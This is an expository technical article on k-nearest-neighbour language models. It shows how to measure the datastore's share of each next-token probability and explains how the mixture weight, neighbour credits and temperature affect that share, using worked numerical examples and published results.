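# How much of a kNN-LM's next-token prediction comes from its datastore

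## How a kNN-LM combines retrieval with a language model

A k-nearest-neighbour language model, or kNN-LM, is a language model with a searchable store of text attached. It makes two separate predictions of the next word and takes a weighted average of them. An ordinary neural network, the base model, makes the first prediction. The second is based on the words that followed the passages in the store most similar to the present text. *Generalization through Memorization* (Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method, and researchers still use it almost unchanged. For example, *Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap* (Liu and Kim, 2026) uses the same steps and averaging weight to study how models handle rare words in grammar tests.

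Although averaging is simple, the datastore's contribution to a prediction can be measured in more than one way.

### Next-token prediction and perplexity

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a context (the tokens so far), it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and these probabilities add up to one. After "The soup needs a pinch of", a decent model gives "salt" a high probability, "pepper" a lower one and "Tuesday" one close to zero. To write text, a program picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the context and runs the model again.

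*Prototype Language Models* (Ley, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes two stages of computation in a standard language model. First, a stack of network layers turns the context into a hidden state, a vector that often has a thousand or more numbers. Then an output head, which holds a vector for each vocabulary token, scores each token by taking the inner product of its vector with the hidden state. A softmax converts the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of these powers. The result is p_LM(y | x), the base model's probability for token y after context x.

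Contexts with similar continuations tend to get similar hidden-state vectors. Khandelwal and colleagues give the example of "Dickens wrote" and "Dickens is the author of". An English speaker who knows none of Dickens's titles can still tell that much the same words may follow both. They hypothesized that networks are better at placing similar contexts together than at predicting the next word.

Researchers usually evaluate a language model by its perplexity on text held out from training. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next, and lower is better. If three successive true tokens received probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, the same as for a model that splits its probability evenly between four tokens at every step. A single true token with probability zero makes the perplexity infinite.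 Perplexity also depends on how a model cuts text into tokens, so perplexities from models with different vocabularies cannot be compared directly. *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning* (Geng, Zhao and Rush, 2024) reports perplexity per word for that reason.

### From a text collection to a second distribution

Building the datastore takes one pass of the base model over a text collection. At every position, the program saves a key-value pair in the datastore. The key is a vector for the context up to that point, and the value is the token that followed. The datastore has one entry per token of text, so a word that occurs 5,000 times in the collection is the value of 5,000 entries, each with its own key. This process does not change the base model's parameters.

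The choice of key vector affects how well a kNN-LM predicts. The base model here is a Transformer, whose layers each contain an attention part, which gathers information from other positions, and a feed-forward part, which processes each position by itself. Khandelwal and colleagues tried six vectors from the final layer as keys. The normalised input to the feed-forward part worked best, with a perplexity of 16.06 on the development set, the held-out text they used to choose settings. The layer's output gave 17.07, and the base model with no datastore gave 17.96. They suggest that the feed-forward part contributes more to prediction and the attention part more to representation, which would explain why a vector from between the two works better as the key.

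At prediction time the base model turns the current context x into a vector f(x) of the same kind, and a search returns the k entries whose keys lie closest to it. Closeness here means squared distance: subtract the two vectors number by number, square the differences and add them up. Each neighbour i, at squared distance d_i, then receives a weight through a softmax over negative distances, so that near neighbours count for much more than far ones. Neighbours often share a value, and the last step adds their weights together:

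p_kNN(y | x) = [sum of exp(−d_i) over the neighbours whose value is y] / [sum of exp(−d_j) over all k neighbours]

A token that isn't the value of any retrieved neighbour gets a kNN probability of exactly zero. Many later versions divide each distance by a temperature before taking the exponential. Nishida, Morishita and colleagues (2025) point out in *Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models* that the 2019 formula has no such term. A higher temperature makes the weights more equal, and as the temperature approaches infinity, every neighbour gets the same weight.

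The mixture weight λ, a number between 0 and 1, then joins the two distributions:

p(y | x) = λ · p_kNN(y | x) + (1 − λ) · p_LM(y | x)

Khandelwal and colleagues tuned λ on held-out text and used that one value for every token. They also needed the base model's term in the formula. Xu, Alon and Neubig (2023), in *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?*, report infinite perplexity for p_kNN alone in every variant they tried, because the true token is sometimes missing from the neighbours.

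The retrieved neighbors are only approximately the nearest, because comparing f(x) with a hundred million keys at every token takes too long. The usual search library, FAISS, groups the keys into clusters in advance and searches only the most promising ones, using compressed copies of the vectors. Khandelwal and colleagues searched 32 of 4,096 clusters, then recomputed the distances of the retrieved entries from the uncompressed keys. Recomputing the distances lowered development perplexity from 16.5 to 16.06 but slowed evaluation. *Efficient Nearest Neighbor Language Models* (He, Neubig and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2021) reports that the full keys take up about 200 GB and that reading them from disk kept evaluation below one token per second. With the approximate distances, He and colleagues reached 277 tokens per second, compared with 3,847 for the base model alone.

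### A worked case

Suppose the vocabulary has only three words, "salt", "sugar" and "pepper", and the context is "The soup needs a pinch of". The search returns four neighbours, with invented distances:

| Stored context | Value | Squared distance | exp(−distance) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "add a small pinch of" | salt | 1.0 | 0.368 | 0.61 |
| "stir in a spoonful of" | sugar | 2.0 | 0.135 | 0.22 |
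| "sweeten it with some" | sugar | 2.5 | 0.082 | 0.14 |
| "season the meat with" | salt | 4.0 | 0.018 | 0.03 |

Dividing each exponential by their total, 0.604, gives the weights. "Salt" gets 0.61 + 0.03 = 0.64, "sugar" gets 0.22 + 0.14 = 0.36, and "pepper" gets 0. "Salt" and "sugar" have two neighbours each, so a plain count would have produced a tie, but "salt" ranks higher because one of its neighbours is a very close context.

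Let the base model give 0.50, 0.20 and 0.30, and set λ to 0.25:

| Next word | p_kNN | p_LM | Retrieval term (0.25 · p_kNN) | Base-model term (0.75 · p_LM) | Final p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| salt | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.160 | 0.375 | 0.535 |
| sugar | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.090 | 0.150 | 0.240 |
| pepper | 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.225 |

The mixture gives "salt" and "sugar" higher probabilities than the base model does, and "pepper" a lower one. Nishida and colleagues state the general rule that, for any λ above zero, the mixture raises a token's probability exactly when p_kNN exceeds p_LM.

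Real retrieval distributions can be far more lopsided than this one. In an example from Khandelwal and colleagues, the test text describes an early New Zealand rugby team and breaks off after "Having made a significant impact on the". The true next word is "development", to which the base model gives a probability of 0.124. The closest stored context concerns the same team, ends in nearly the same words, and is also followed by "development". It gets 0.998 of the retrieval weight, while the next neighbour, about a club called Glebe, gets 0.00012. With λ at 0.25, the final probability of "development" is about 0.34. *Memory Decoder* (2025) describes similar concentration as typical, with non-zero probability on only two or three of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary.

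### The result of 2019

The original experiment used WikiText-103, a benchmark of Wikipedia articles with 103 million tokens of training text. The base model was a Transformer with 247 million parameters, which is small by present standards. Khandelwal and colleagues built the datastore from the same 103 million tokens used to train the model, and retrieved k = 1,024 neighbours for each prediction. Retrieval lowered test perplexity from 18.65 to 16.12, which means the geometric mean probability of the true token rose by about 16%. The perplexity of 15.79 given in the paper's abstract was obtained by also adding a cache of earlier text from the document under test.

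People were surprised that the datastore held only text that the base model had already trained on. In a second experiment, Khandelwal and colleagues added new text by giving a model trained on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia a datastore of about 3 billion tokens. This lowered its test perplexity from 19.59 to 13.73, better than the 15.17 of a model trained on all 3 billion.

When He and colleagues compared the two distributions token by token on the WikiText-103 validation set, p_kNN was at least as high as p_LM for only 39% of the true tokens. Mixing made the other 61% less likely. Perplexity still improves because a token's probability can rise by a much larger factor than it can fall. With λ at 0.25, a token can lose at most a quarter of its probability, even if no neighbour has it as a value, whereas the probability of "development" nearly tripled.

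Later results vary with the model and especially with the text in the datastore. Nishida and colleagues lowered the perplexity of GPT2-XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, from 14.37 to 10.74 on WikiText-103. This drop is larger than the original one, but OpenAI had excluded Wikipedia from GPT-2's training data, so the datastore supplied a kind of text that was scarce in that data. With the 2024 model Llama-3-8B, Geng and colleagues lowered perplexity only from 9.70 to 9.32, using a datastore that included WikiText-103's training text. When they used a datastore of mathematics textbooks instead, perplexity on the same Wikipedia text rose to 10.37, which is worse than without retrieval.

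### What counts as the datastore's contribution

Go back to "salt" and its final probability of 0.535. How much of that is due to the datastore?

The mixture weight, 0.25, and the datastore share are two measures of the datastore's contribution, but neither shows how much the prediction would change without it. Khandelwal and colleagues treat the weight as a measure of reliance: when the best λ went up with the size of the datastore, they wrote that the model "relies more" on the retrieval component. The datastore share is the fraction of the final probability that comes from the retrieval term, which for "salt" is 0.160 / 0.535, or about 30%. Both are correct as arithmetic. Yet if the base model predicts alone, the probability of "salt" drops only from 0.535 to 0.50, a loss of less than 7%, because the quarter of the weight that retrieval held goes back to the base model, which already favoured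 "salt". "Pepper" has a datastore share of zero, but removing the datastore would raise its probability from 0.225 to 0.30.

A removal effect is the change in a token's probability, or in its log probability, from removing the datastore or some of its entries. The drop for "salt" and the rise for "pepper" are both removal effects. The mixture weight and the datastore share are not defined as removal effects. Either might still track them well in practice, but that has to be measured.

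The datastore's share of a prediction matters in practice because datastore entries are used to credit output to source text, and that credit is useful only if the text made a difference to the prediction. Ley and colleagues explain that in an ordinary language model, the influence of a training example is spread over many parameters and is difficult to recover afterwards, whereas a datastore entry can be identified and deleted individually. *SILO Language Models* (2023) uses this property by keeping legally risky text out of training and storing it only in a datastore. It claims that this supports sentence-level attribution and lets the owners of texts withdraw them. *TokenShapley* (2025) uses a kNN-LM datastore to credit individual generated tokens to source text.

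This property is usually called faithfulness. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines it as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) uses essentially the same definition. In the narrower case of a number that assigns credit, the number is faithful to the extent that it matches how much the credited thing drove the prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation looks to people. The rugby passage is a plausible source of "development", but it would look just as plausible if the base model had already given the word a probability of 0.99.

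Jacovi and Goldberg argue that someone still has to verify the claim that a method is "inherently interpretable". Their warning applies to a kNN-LM, which is easy to trust because its formula is visible. They cite attention weights, which researchers read as explanations until several studies cast doubt on them. They also argue that faithfulness should be judged by degree, because nearly every method would fail a strict yes-or-no standard.

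Researchers test faithfulness by proxy because they cannot observe a model's reasoning directly. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes testing whether someone who has read an explanation can predict the model's answers to similar questions better than someone who has not. The older approach, erasure, deletes whatever the explanation ranks as important and checks whether the prediction changes. Sun calls the validation of such measures an open problem, in part because deleting words can leave the model with text unlike anything it normally processes. Switching off a whole datastore avoids creating such unusual text, since the base model still receives the same context and its own distribution was already part of the calculation.

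## Splitting one token's probability into two parts

A token's final probability p is the sum of λ · p_kNN and (1 − λ) · p_LM, and each term makes up some fraction of it. The datastore share is the retrieval term's fraction:

r = λ · p_kNN / p = λ · p_kNN / [λ · p_kNN + (1 − λ) · p_LM]

The base model's fraction is the rest, 1 − r. Computing r requires no estimation or extra run of the model, because a kNN-LM already uses λ, p_kNN and p_LM to make its prediction. The base model's softmax never outputs an exact zero, so whenever λ is below 1, p is above zero and r is defined.

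Dividing r by 1 − r makes it easier to see what moves the share:

r / (1 − r) = [λ / (1 − λ)] × [p_kNN / p_LM]

The datastore's share of a token's probability depends only on the mixture weight λ and the ratio of p_kNN to p_LM. With λ at 0.25, the share is 25% if both components give the token the same probability. For a share of 50%, p_kNN has to be three times p_LM, and for 90% it has to be 27 times p_LM. Nishida and colleagues report that Wang, Song and colleagues (2023), in *kNN-LM does not improve open-ended text generation*, found that adding the datastore made predictions worse for most individual tokens. A prediction gets worse exactly when p_kNN is below p_LM, so with a fixed weight, the datastore's share is smaller than the weight for most true tokens.

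### The share as a probability

The share r is also a probability. Suppose a program chooses the datastore with probability λ and the base model otherwise, then draws the next token from the chosen distribution. Given only the token, the probability that it came from the datastore is exactly r.

Counting draws in the soup example from the previous section shows why. There, λ is 0.25, and "salt" has a probability of 0.64 under retrieval and 0.50 under the base model. In 10,000 draws, the coin picks the datastore about 2,500 times, and about 1,600 of those draws give "salt". It picks the base model about 7,500 times, and about 3,750 of those give "salt". So about 1,600 of the 5,350 "salt" draws, or 30%, came from the datastore.

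The general rule is Bayes' theorem, which updates a probability in the light of an observation:

P(datastore | token) = P(datastore) · P(token | datastore) / P(token) = λ · p_kNN / p

Statisticians have long used this calculation. Grosse and Srivastava's lecture notes, *Mixture models*, work through a mixture of two bell curves, centred on 0 and 6, where the first curve has a weight of 0.7. The value 2 has a density of about 0.054 under the first curve and 0.027 under the second, so observing it raises the probability that the first curve produced it from 0.7 to 0.824. Christopher Bishop's textbook chapter *Mixture Models and EM* calls the weight the component's prior probability and the updated figure its posterior probability. Bishop also calls the posterior probability the component's "responsibility" for the observation. The datastore share is the retrieval component's responsibility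 for one token.

Language-model researchers also describe mixtures this way. *Connecting and Comparing Language Model Interpolation Techniques* (2019) starts from the formula p(w | h) = Σ p(i | h) · p(w | i, h), where the weight p(i | h) is the probability of component i given the preceding words h. *Get To The Point* (2017) introduced the pointer-generator network, a summarization model that mixes a distribution over its vocabulary with a distribution over the words of the source document. The paper calls the mixture weight a "soft switch" between generating a word and copying one.

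In practice, a kNN-LM usually mixes the two distributions and then samples the token once from the result, as *Nearest Neighbor Speculative Decoding for LLM Generation and Attribution* (2024) describes, instead of tossing the coin. *Rethinking LLM Ensembling from the Perspective of Mixture Models* (2026) gives the same order of steps for standard combinations of several language models. Mixing first gives every token the same probability as tossing the coin first, but it leaves no fact about which component a particular token came from. The share then describes an equivalent program that does toss the coin. It is still well defined when no token is sampled, as when researchers score an existing text or a program always takes the most probable token.

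The datastore's share of a token's probability can differ from the mixture weight, because it also depends on how probable each component made that token. The same is true of the pointer-generator network, which can generate a word or copy it. *To Point or Not to Point* (2021) describes that network's switch as explicitly weighting the influence of generation and copying on a word's probability, but the switch alone only sets how much of the whole distribution comes from each mechanism. Some researchers have treated each word's origin as known. *Deep Latent-Variable Models for Text Generation* (2022) describes one shortcut, which is to assume that every output word that also occurs in the source document is a copy. The equivalent in a kNN-LM would be to credit the datastore with all of a token's probability whenever some neighbour has that token as its value. For "salt", the datastore's share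 would then be 100% instead of 30%.

### Three tokens with the same weight

Khandelwal and colleagues printed both probabilities for several tokens from their WikiText-103 experiments, where the best mixture weight was 0.25. That is enough to compute the shares, and three of the examples show how far a share can lie from the weight:

| True next token | p_kNN | p_LM | Retrieval term | Base-model term | Final p | Datastore share |
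|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| development | 0.998 | 0.124 | 0.2495 | 0.0930 | 0.343 | 73% |
| 1998 | 0.959 | 0.503 | 0.2398 | 0.3773 | 0.617 | 39% |
| develops | 0.031 | 0.007 | 0.0078 | 0.0053 | 0.013 | 60% |

The token "development" ends the rugby passage from the previous section. Retrieval gave it a probability close to 1 and the base model gave it a lower one, so nearly three quarters of the final probability comes from the datastore.

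For "1998", the text is about a U2 song and ends at "For the PopMart Tour of 1997—". Retrieval gave "1998" nearly as high a probability as it gave "development", and the retrieval terms differ by only 0.01. Retrieval's share is much lower for "1998" because the base model gave it about an even chance, as a year that follows "1997—" isn't hard to guess.

The third text describes a mushroom, *Mycena maculata*, and stops after "In age, it". Many verbs could come next. Retrieval gave "develops" about 3% and the base model gave it less than 1%, but the datastore's share is 60% because p_kNN is more than four times p_LM. A large share doesn't mean that retrieval was confident or that the token was likely. The share is less precise here than in the other two rows because the published p_LM of 0.007 could be rounded from anything between 0.0065 and 0.0075. With rounding in both probabilities, the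 true share is between about 58% and 62%.

All three shares are above 25% because Khandelwal and colleagues chose examples in which retrieval gave the true token a higher probability than the base model did. The share exceeds the weight in every such case, so these examples don't show what a typical share is.

### Credit for single neighbours

The retrieval term is itself a sum over neighbours, so the split can go one level further down. If neighbour i has softmax weight w_i and its value is the token in question, its credit is

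r_i = λ · w_i / p

and a neighbour with any other value gets zero. The credits add up to r exactly. In the coin-tossing version there is now an extra step: after the coin selects the datastore, the program picks neighbour i with probability w_i and outputs its value. The credit r_i is the probability that the token came from that neighbour. The pointer-generator formula has the same structure, with one term for each word of the source document.

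For "salt", the stored context "add a small pinch of" has a weight of 0.61 and contributes 0.25 × 0.61 / 0.535, or 28.5%, of the token's probability. "Season the meat with" has a weight of 0.03 and contributes 1.4%. Together they make up the datastore's 30%.

Khandelwal and colleagues also list the weights of some individual neighbours. The table below adds a fourth token from their paper, "Carmen", which follows "as Micaela in Bizet's" in a text about a singer's debut. Retrieval gave it a probability of 0.624 and the base model 0.167. The final probability was 0.281, and 55% of that came from retrieval.

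| Token | End of the stored context | Value | Softmax weight | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| development | "Warbrick had a lasting impact on the" | development | 0.998 | 72.8% |
| development | "Glebe immediately made a big impact on the" | district | 0.00012 | 0 |
| development | "The series has had a significant impact on the" | development | 0.00000092 | 0.00007% |
| 1998 | "the second half of PopMart Tour (1997—" | 1998 | 0.936 | 37.9% |
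| 1998 | "previous stretches in the Super League, 1997—" | 2002 | 0.0071 | 0 |
| 1998 | "weather-related construction delays due to the El Nino" | 1998 | 0.0015 | 0.06% |
| Carmen | "brought five new operas to the theatre, including Bizet's" | Carmen | 0.356 | 31.6% |
| Carmen | "is based on themes from Georges Bizet's" | opera | 0.0937 | 0 |
| Carmen | "the London premieres of such operas as Bizet's" | Carmen | 0.0686 | 6.1% |

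For "development", practically all of the datastore's contribution comes from one passage. For "Carmen", the two listed passages that contain the word account for about 38 of the datastore's 55 percentage points, and the rest comes from neighbours that the paper doesn't print. So a large datastore share can come from several passages, in which case anyone naming the token's source would have to name more than one.

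The formula accounts for a passage's relevance only through its distance. The sentence about El Nino concerns construction delays and has nothing to do with U2, but it gets a little credit because its value is "1998". The Super League sentence ends in exactly the right characters, "1997—", but gets none because its value is "2002". It still affects the prediction by taking up softmax weight that the other neighbours would otherwise share, so deleting it would slightly raise the probability of "1998".

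*TokenShapley* credits neighbours differently, using Shapley values from game theory. A member's Shapley value is the average amount by which the group's result changes when that member joins, taken over all the orders in which the members could join. An existing method uses Shapley values to divide up a score for nearest-neighbour classifiers. *TokenShapley* notes that the kNN distribution closely resembles this score and adapts the method to stored contexts. A neighbour with the wrong value can then receive negative credit, since adding it can lower the score. The credits r_i are never negative, because they divide up only the token's final probability, without accounting for what competed against the token.

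*MLP Memory* (2025) trains a compact network to output a kNN-like distribution directly from the context vector, which avoids both the search and a datastore that can take up nearly 500 GB even for a small GPT-2 model. If a program mixes that distribution with the base model's by the same weighted sum, it can still calculate how much each part contributes to a token's probability. But it can't divide the retrieval part among neighbours, because it no longer retrieves stored passages at prediction time.

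### Other candidates in the same context

The datastore's share of a token's probability can differ between tokens even when the context, neighbours and weight are the same. In the soup example, the share is 30% for "salt", 37.5% for "sugar" and zero for "pepper". "Sugar" has the largest share, although retrieval gives "salt" a higher probability, because the share depends on the ratio of the retrieval probability to the language model's probability. That ratio is 1.8 for "sugar" and 1.28 for "salt".

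The shares do have a fixed average. Weight each candidate's share by its final probability, and the total is always λ:

0.535 × 0.299 + 0.240 × 0.375 + 0.225 × 0 = 0.25

In coin-tossing terms, the next token has a 25% chance of coming from the datastore before we see it. Seeing the token can raise or lower that chance, so a statement such as "the datastore's share of this prediction is 39%" is incomplete without the token it refers to.

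"Pepper" has a share of zero because no neighbour has it as a value, which is common for rare words. Nishida and colleagues measured how often the true token appears at least once among the neighbours. With 1,024 neighbours per prediction, tokens that occur at least 100,000 times in the datastore appeared almost every time. Tokens that occur fewer than ten times appeared less than half the time, so their share is exactly zero on most of their occurrences. "FreeBSD" occurs six times in the datastore, and on 48% of its appearances in the test text no neighbour had it as a value. With only 16 neighbours, any token with fewer than about 10,000 occurrences appeared less than half the time. A share of zero therefore does not show that the datastore lacks the word, because the search may have stopped too early.

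The share also leaves open whether retrieval changed the model's top choice, which matters for any program that always outputs the most probable token. In the two invented cases below, λ is 0.25 and "salt" comes out on top:

| Case | Token | p_LM | p_kNN | Final p | Datastore share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same top token | salt | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.550 | 45% |
| | sugar | 0.35 | 0 | 0.263 | 0 |
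| | pepper | 0.25 | 0 | 0.188 | 0 |
| New top token | salt | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.413 | 18% |
| | sugar | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.395 | 13% |
| | pepper | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.193 | 65% |

In the upper case, the datastore contributes 45% of the probability of the winning token, "salt", but "salt" would also have won without retrieval. In the lower case, the datastore contributes only 18% of the probability of "salt", yet retrieval changes the winner from "sugar" to "salt". Retrieval lowered the probability of "salt" from 0.45 to 0.413, but it lowered the probability of "sugar" by more, so "salt" moved ahead. "Pepper" has by far the largest datastore share and still ranks last.

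The definition of the share can be rearranged to p = (1 − λ) · p_LM / (1 − r). Since 1 − λ is the same for every candidate, retrieval can lift one token above another only if the lifted token has the larger share. A token with a share of zero can therefore never overtake another. To tell whether the winner overtook a rival, we need the rival's share and the base model's original probabilities as well as the winner's share.

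### Why averaging log probabilities gives no such split

The datastore has a definite share of each prediction because a kNN-LM averages probabilities. A weighted average of two distributions is also a distribution, as *Adaptation Approaches for Nearest Neighbor Language Models* (2022) notes, so the datastore term and the language model term add up to the final probability.

Averaging is only one way to combine predictions. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) lists the weighted sum next to the weighted product, the minimum and the maximum. The product is the main rival, and it amounts to averaging log probabilities. *How Do Neural Sequence Models Generalize?* (2021) sets out both methods. With the weights used here, the log version is

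log p = λ · log p_kNN + (1 − λ) · log p_LM − log Z

Z is the sum of the unnormalised products over the whole vocabulary. *Local word statistics affect reading times independently of surprisal* (2021) explains that multiplying probabilities changes their total, so the formula needs Z to scale the results back to a sum of one.

Applied to the soup example, the log version gives "salt" 0.70, "sugar" 0.30 and "pepper" zero. The logarithm of 0.70 is about −0.36 and consists of three pieces:

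| Piece | Value for "salt" |
|---|---|
| 0.25 · log p_kNN | −0.11 |
| 0.75 · log p_LM | −0.52 |
| −log Z | +0.27 |

These pieces add up, but they don't divide the probability between two sources. The last piece belongs to neither source because it depends on both distributions and on every word in the vocabulary. Leaving it out makes things worse. The retrieval piece would then be 18% of the remainder, but that share would shrink as retrieval gave "salt" more probability, and it would reach zero if retrieval became completely certain of "salt", because log p_kNN would then be zero.

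The coin-tossing picture also fails for the product. *Lossless Vocabulary Reduction for Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2025) intuitively describes an average as drawing from one distribution picked at random, and a product as drawing the same token from all the distributions at once. If both components must produce "salt" before the program outputs it, the token can't be attributed to just one of them.

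*Lossless Vocabulary Reduction* nonetheless argues that products suit next-token prediction better. An average can output a token that has a high probability under one model but a low probability under the others, which may then make the models' next predictions worse. *When to Ensemble* (2025) uses a product to concentrate probability on tokens that all the models support. In a kNN-LM, a product would be a serious problem because most of the vocabulary has a retrieval probability of exactly zero. All of those tokens would be ruled out, as "pepper" was, however high their probability under the base model.

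Even in an ordinary kNN-LM, the split applies to the probability and not to its logarithm, which is used to compute perplexity. The logarithm of a sum doesn't separate into one part per term. The datastore supplies 60% of the 0.013 probability given to "develops", but it can't be credited with 60% of the log probability of −4.3.

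## Choosing one fixed mixture weight

Every share in the previous section depends on λ, which was 0.25, the value Khandelwal and colleagues chose by tuning on held-out text. Most later work tunes a fixed weight the same way or reuses theirs.

### How to tune the weight

A fixed λ is chosen using text that is in neither the base model's training data nor the datastore. The base model runs over this text once, with one datastore search per token, and the p_kNN and p_LM of the token that actually came next are saved for each position. The score for any candidate λ is the sum of log(λ · p_kNN + (1 − λ) · p_LM) over all positions. The best λ has the highest score, and therefore the lowest perplexity.

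Once the probabilities that the model and the datastore give each correct token are saved, you can try any number of mixture weights without rerunning the model or the neighbour search. The development set of WikiText-103 has about 250,000 tokens, so the saved file holds about half a million numbers, two per token. Khandelwal and colleagues needed about 25 minutes to run through that set with 1,024 neighbours per token. The total log-likelihood has a single peak as λ goes from 0 to 1 (unless the two components agree on the probability of every correct token), so a search for the best λ can't get stuck on a second-best value.

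The text used to tune λ must stay out of the datastore. Otherwise, each context would retrieve its own entry, at distance zero, along with the correct next token. The best λ would then be close to 1 and useless for new text. *Memory Decoder* needs retrieval distributions for text that is in its datastore, so it discards the nearest neighbour when its key is identical to the query.

This kind of tuning is older than neural language models. An n-gram model predicts the next word by counting what followed the last few words in its training text. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues, 2026) explains that long contexts rarely recur exactly, and that plain counting gives zero probability to any continuation it hasn't seen. Jelinek-Mercer smoothing therefore averages the estimates from longer and shorter contexts, using fixed weights commonly tuned on held-out text.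 In a kNN-LM, the base model serves as the shorter context and gives some probability to words missing from the retrieved neighbors. The kNN-LM also builds on the cache model, which stores hidden states from earlier in the document and retrieves from them, so it can easily repeat a rare word. Khandelwal and colleagues took their weighted sum from a 2017 cache model by Grave, Cissé and Joulin.

### The average share equals the weight

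A token's log probability can't be split between the two components, but maximising the total log probability still leads back to the datastore share r. The slope of the total with respect to λ is

slope = sum over tokens of (p_kNN − p_LM) / p

By the definition of the share, p_kNN / p equals r / λ, and p_LM / p equals (1 − r) / (1 − λ). Substituting both gives

slope = [sum over tokens of (r − λ)] / [λ · (1 − λ)]

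If the best λ lies strictly between 0 and 1, the slope there is zero, so the differences r − λ add up to zero over the tuning tokens. The average datastore share r is therefore exactly λ.

For the five invented tokens below, the best weight is 0.25:

| Token | p_kNN | p_LM | Final p | Datastore share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.225 | 90% |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.400 | 25% |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.500 | 10% |
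| 4 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.600 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.150 | 0 |
| Average | | | | 25% |

Only token 2 has a share equal to the weight, because both components happened to give it the same probability. A well-tuned fixed weight is right on average but can be far off for any particular token. *You can't pick your neighbors, or can you?* (2022) makes the related point that a single weight is limiting because it can't increase when the retrieved contexts are clearly relevant.

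The slope also shows whether a weight is too low or too high. With λ at 0.10, the average share across these tokens is 18%, which is above λ, so the weight is too low. With λ at 0.50, the average share is 34%, so the weight is too high. Repeatedly replacing λ with the average share moves it from 0.50 to 0.34, 0.28 and 0.26, and eventually to 0.25. This is the expectation-maximization algorithm, the "EM" in the title of Bishop's chapter. Perplexity on the five tokens is 3.87 for the base model alone, 3.17 at a weight of 0.10, 3.01 at 0.25 and 3.27 at 0.50.

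The average in the previous section covered all the candidates for a single position, weighted by their final probabilities, and it equals λ for any choice of λ. The average here covers the tokens that actually occurred, and it equals λ only when the weight suits the text. Anyone who has borrowed a weight from another system can therefore check it by averaging the shares over those tokens and comparing the result with λ.

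The slope at λ = 0 shows that the best weight is above zero whenever the average of p_kNN / p_LM is above 1. A few very large ratios can raise the average above 1 even when retrieval makes most tokens less likely, as He and colleagues found it did for 61% of tokens. In the table, the ratio is 27 for token 1 and at most 1 for the others, and the average is 5.7.

A token that matches none of its neighbours' values gets a share of zero, so the average share, and therefore the best λ, can't exceed the fraction of tokens that match at least one. For the five tokens, this limit is 60%.

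### What moves the weight

The weights below come from tuning on held-out text. The last four are for *Memory Decoder*, which replaces the datastore in the mixture with a small network trained to imitate a retrieval distribution.

| Source | Setting | Best weight |
|---|---|---|
| Khandelwal and colleagues | WikiText-103 model, datastore of its own training text | 0.25 |
| | Model used on a new domain, datastore from that domain | 0.65 |
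| Xu and colleagues | Approximate search, approximate distances | 0.271 |
| | Approximate search, exact distances | 0.176 |
| | Exact search, exact distances | 0.172 |
| | Approximate search and distances, keys from the layer's output | 0.065 |
| *Memory Decoder* | Mixed with GPT-2 small | 0.80 |
| | Mixed with GPT-2 medium | 0.60 |
| | Mixed with GPT-2 large | 0.55 |
| | Mixed with GPT-2 XL | 0.55 |

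The weight of 0.65 is for domain adaptation, which Khandelwal and colleagues tested by giving a model trained on Wikipedia a datastore of books. The base model did poorly on books, with a test perplexity of 34.84, and retrieval lowered this to 20.47. When p_LM is low for the true tokens, the ratio p_kNN / p_LM is higher, which increases the datastore's share at any given weight. The average share then exceeds the old λ, and the peak moves to a higher λ, where the average share and λ are equal again.

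A larger datastore also raises the best weight, by improving p_kNN. Khandelwal and colleagues kept the base model fixed and built datastores from increasingly large random samples of their 3-billion-token collection. The best λ rose as the datastore grew, probably because a larger datastore is more likely to contain a very close match. *SILO Language Models* reports a consistent trend in perplexity, which fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the datastore's size.

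The *Memory Decoder* rows vary only the base model. The same 124-million-parameter network has a weight of 0.80 when combined with GPT-2 small and 0.55 when combined with GPT-2 XL. A component's weight can therefore drop by almost a third even when the component stays the same.

Xu and colleagues held even more constant. Their first three rows use the same base model, stored text and evaluation text, and differ only in how precisely the program finds neighbours and measures distances. Nearly all of the drop in the best weight from 0.271 to 0.172 comes from replacing the library's approximate distances with exact ones. Also finding the true nearest neighbours hardly changes it. The choice of key vector has a larger effect. With keys from the final layer's output instead of the input to its feed-forward part, the best weight is only 0.065.

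In these tests, removing both approximations also made predictions worse, raising perplexity from 19.17 to 19.74. Xu and colleagues suspect that the approximations act as a regulariser, keeping the retrieval component from fitting the training text too closely. That is hard to reconcile with the original experiment, in which exact distances improved perplexity. Part of the disagreement comes from the temperature, which neither comparison adjusted.

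### Temperature and the weight

The temperature divides each squared distance before the softmax, so the 2019 formula corresponds to a temperature of 1. Changing only the temperature in the soup example has this effect:

| Temperature | p_kNN of "salt" | p_kNN of "sugar" | Share for "salt" | Share for "sugar" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 40% | 3% |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 30% | 37.5% |
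| 2 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 26% | 44% |

Every row uses the same neighbours and λ, but at the lowest temperature the datastore supplies almost none of the probability of "sugar", and at the highest it supplies a larger share of the probability of "sugar" than of "salt".

A temperature of 1 is arbitrary because its effect depends on the scale of the model's vectors. Doubling the length of every vector would quadruple the squared distances without changing the order of the neighbours, and would have the same effect on the softmax as dividing the temperature by four. A different base model generally produces vectors on a different scale, so it needs its own temperature. The kNN-LMs that *Memory Decoder* uses for comparison have a temperature of 1 with GPT-2 small and medium but 13 with the large and XL models.

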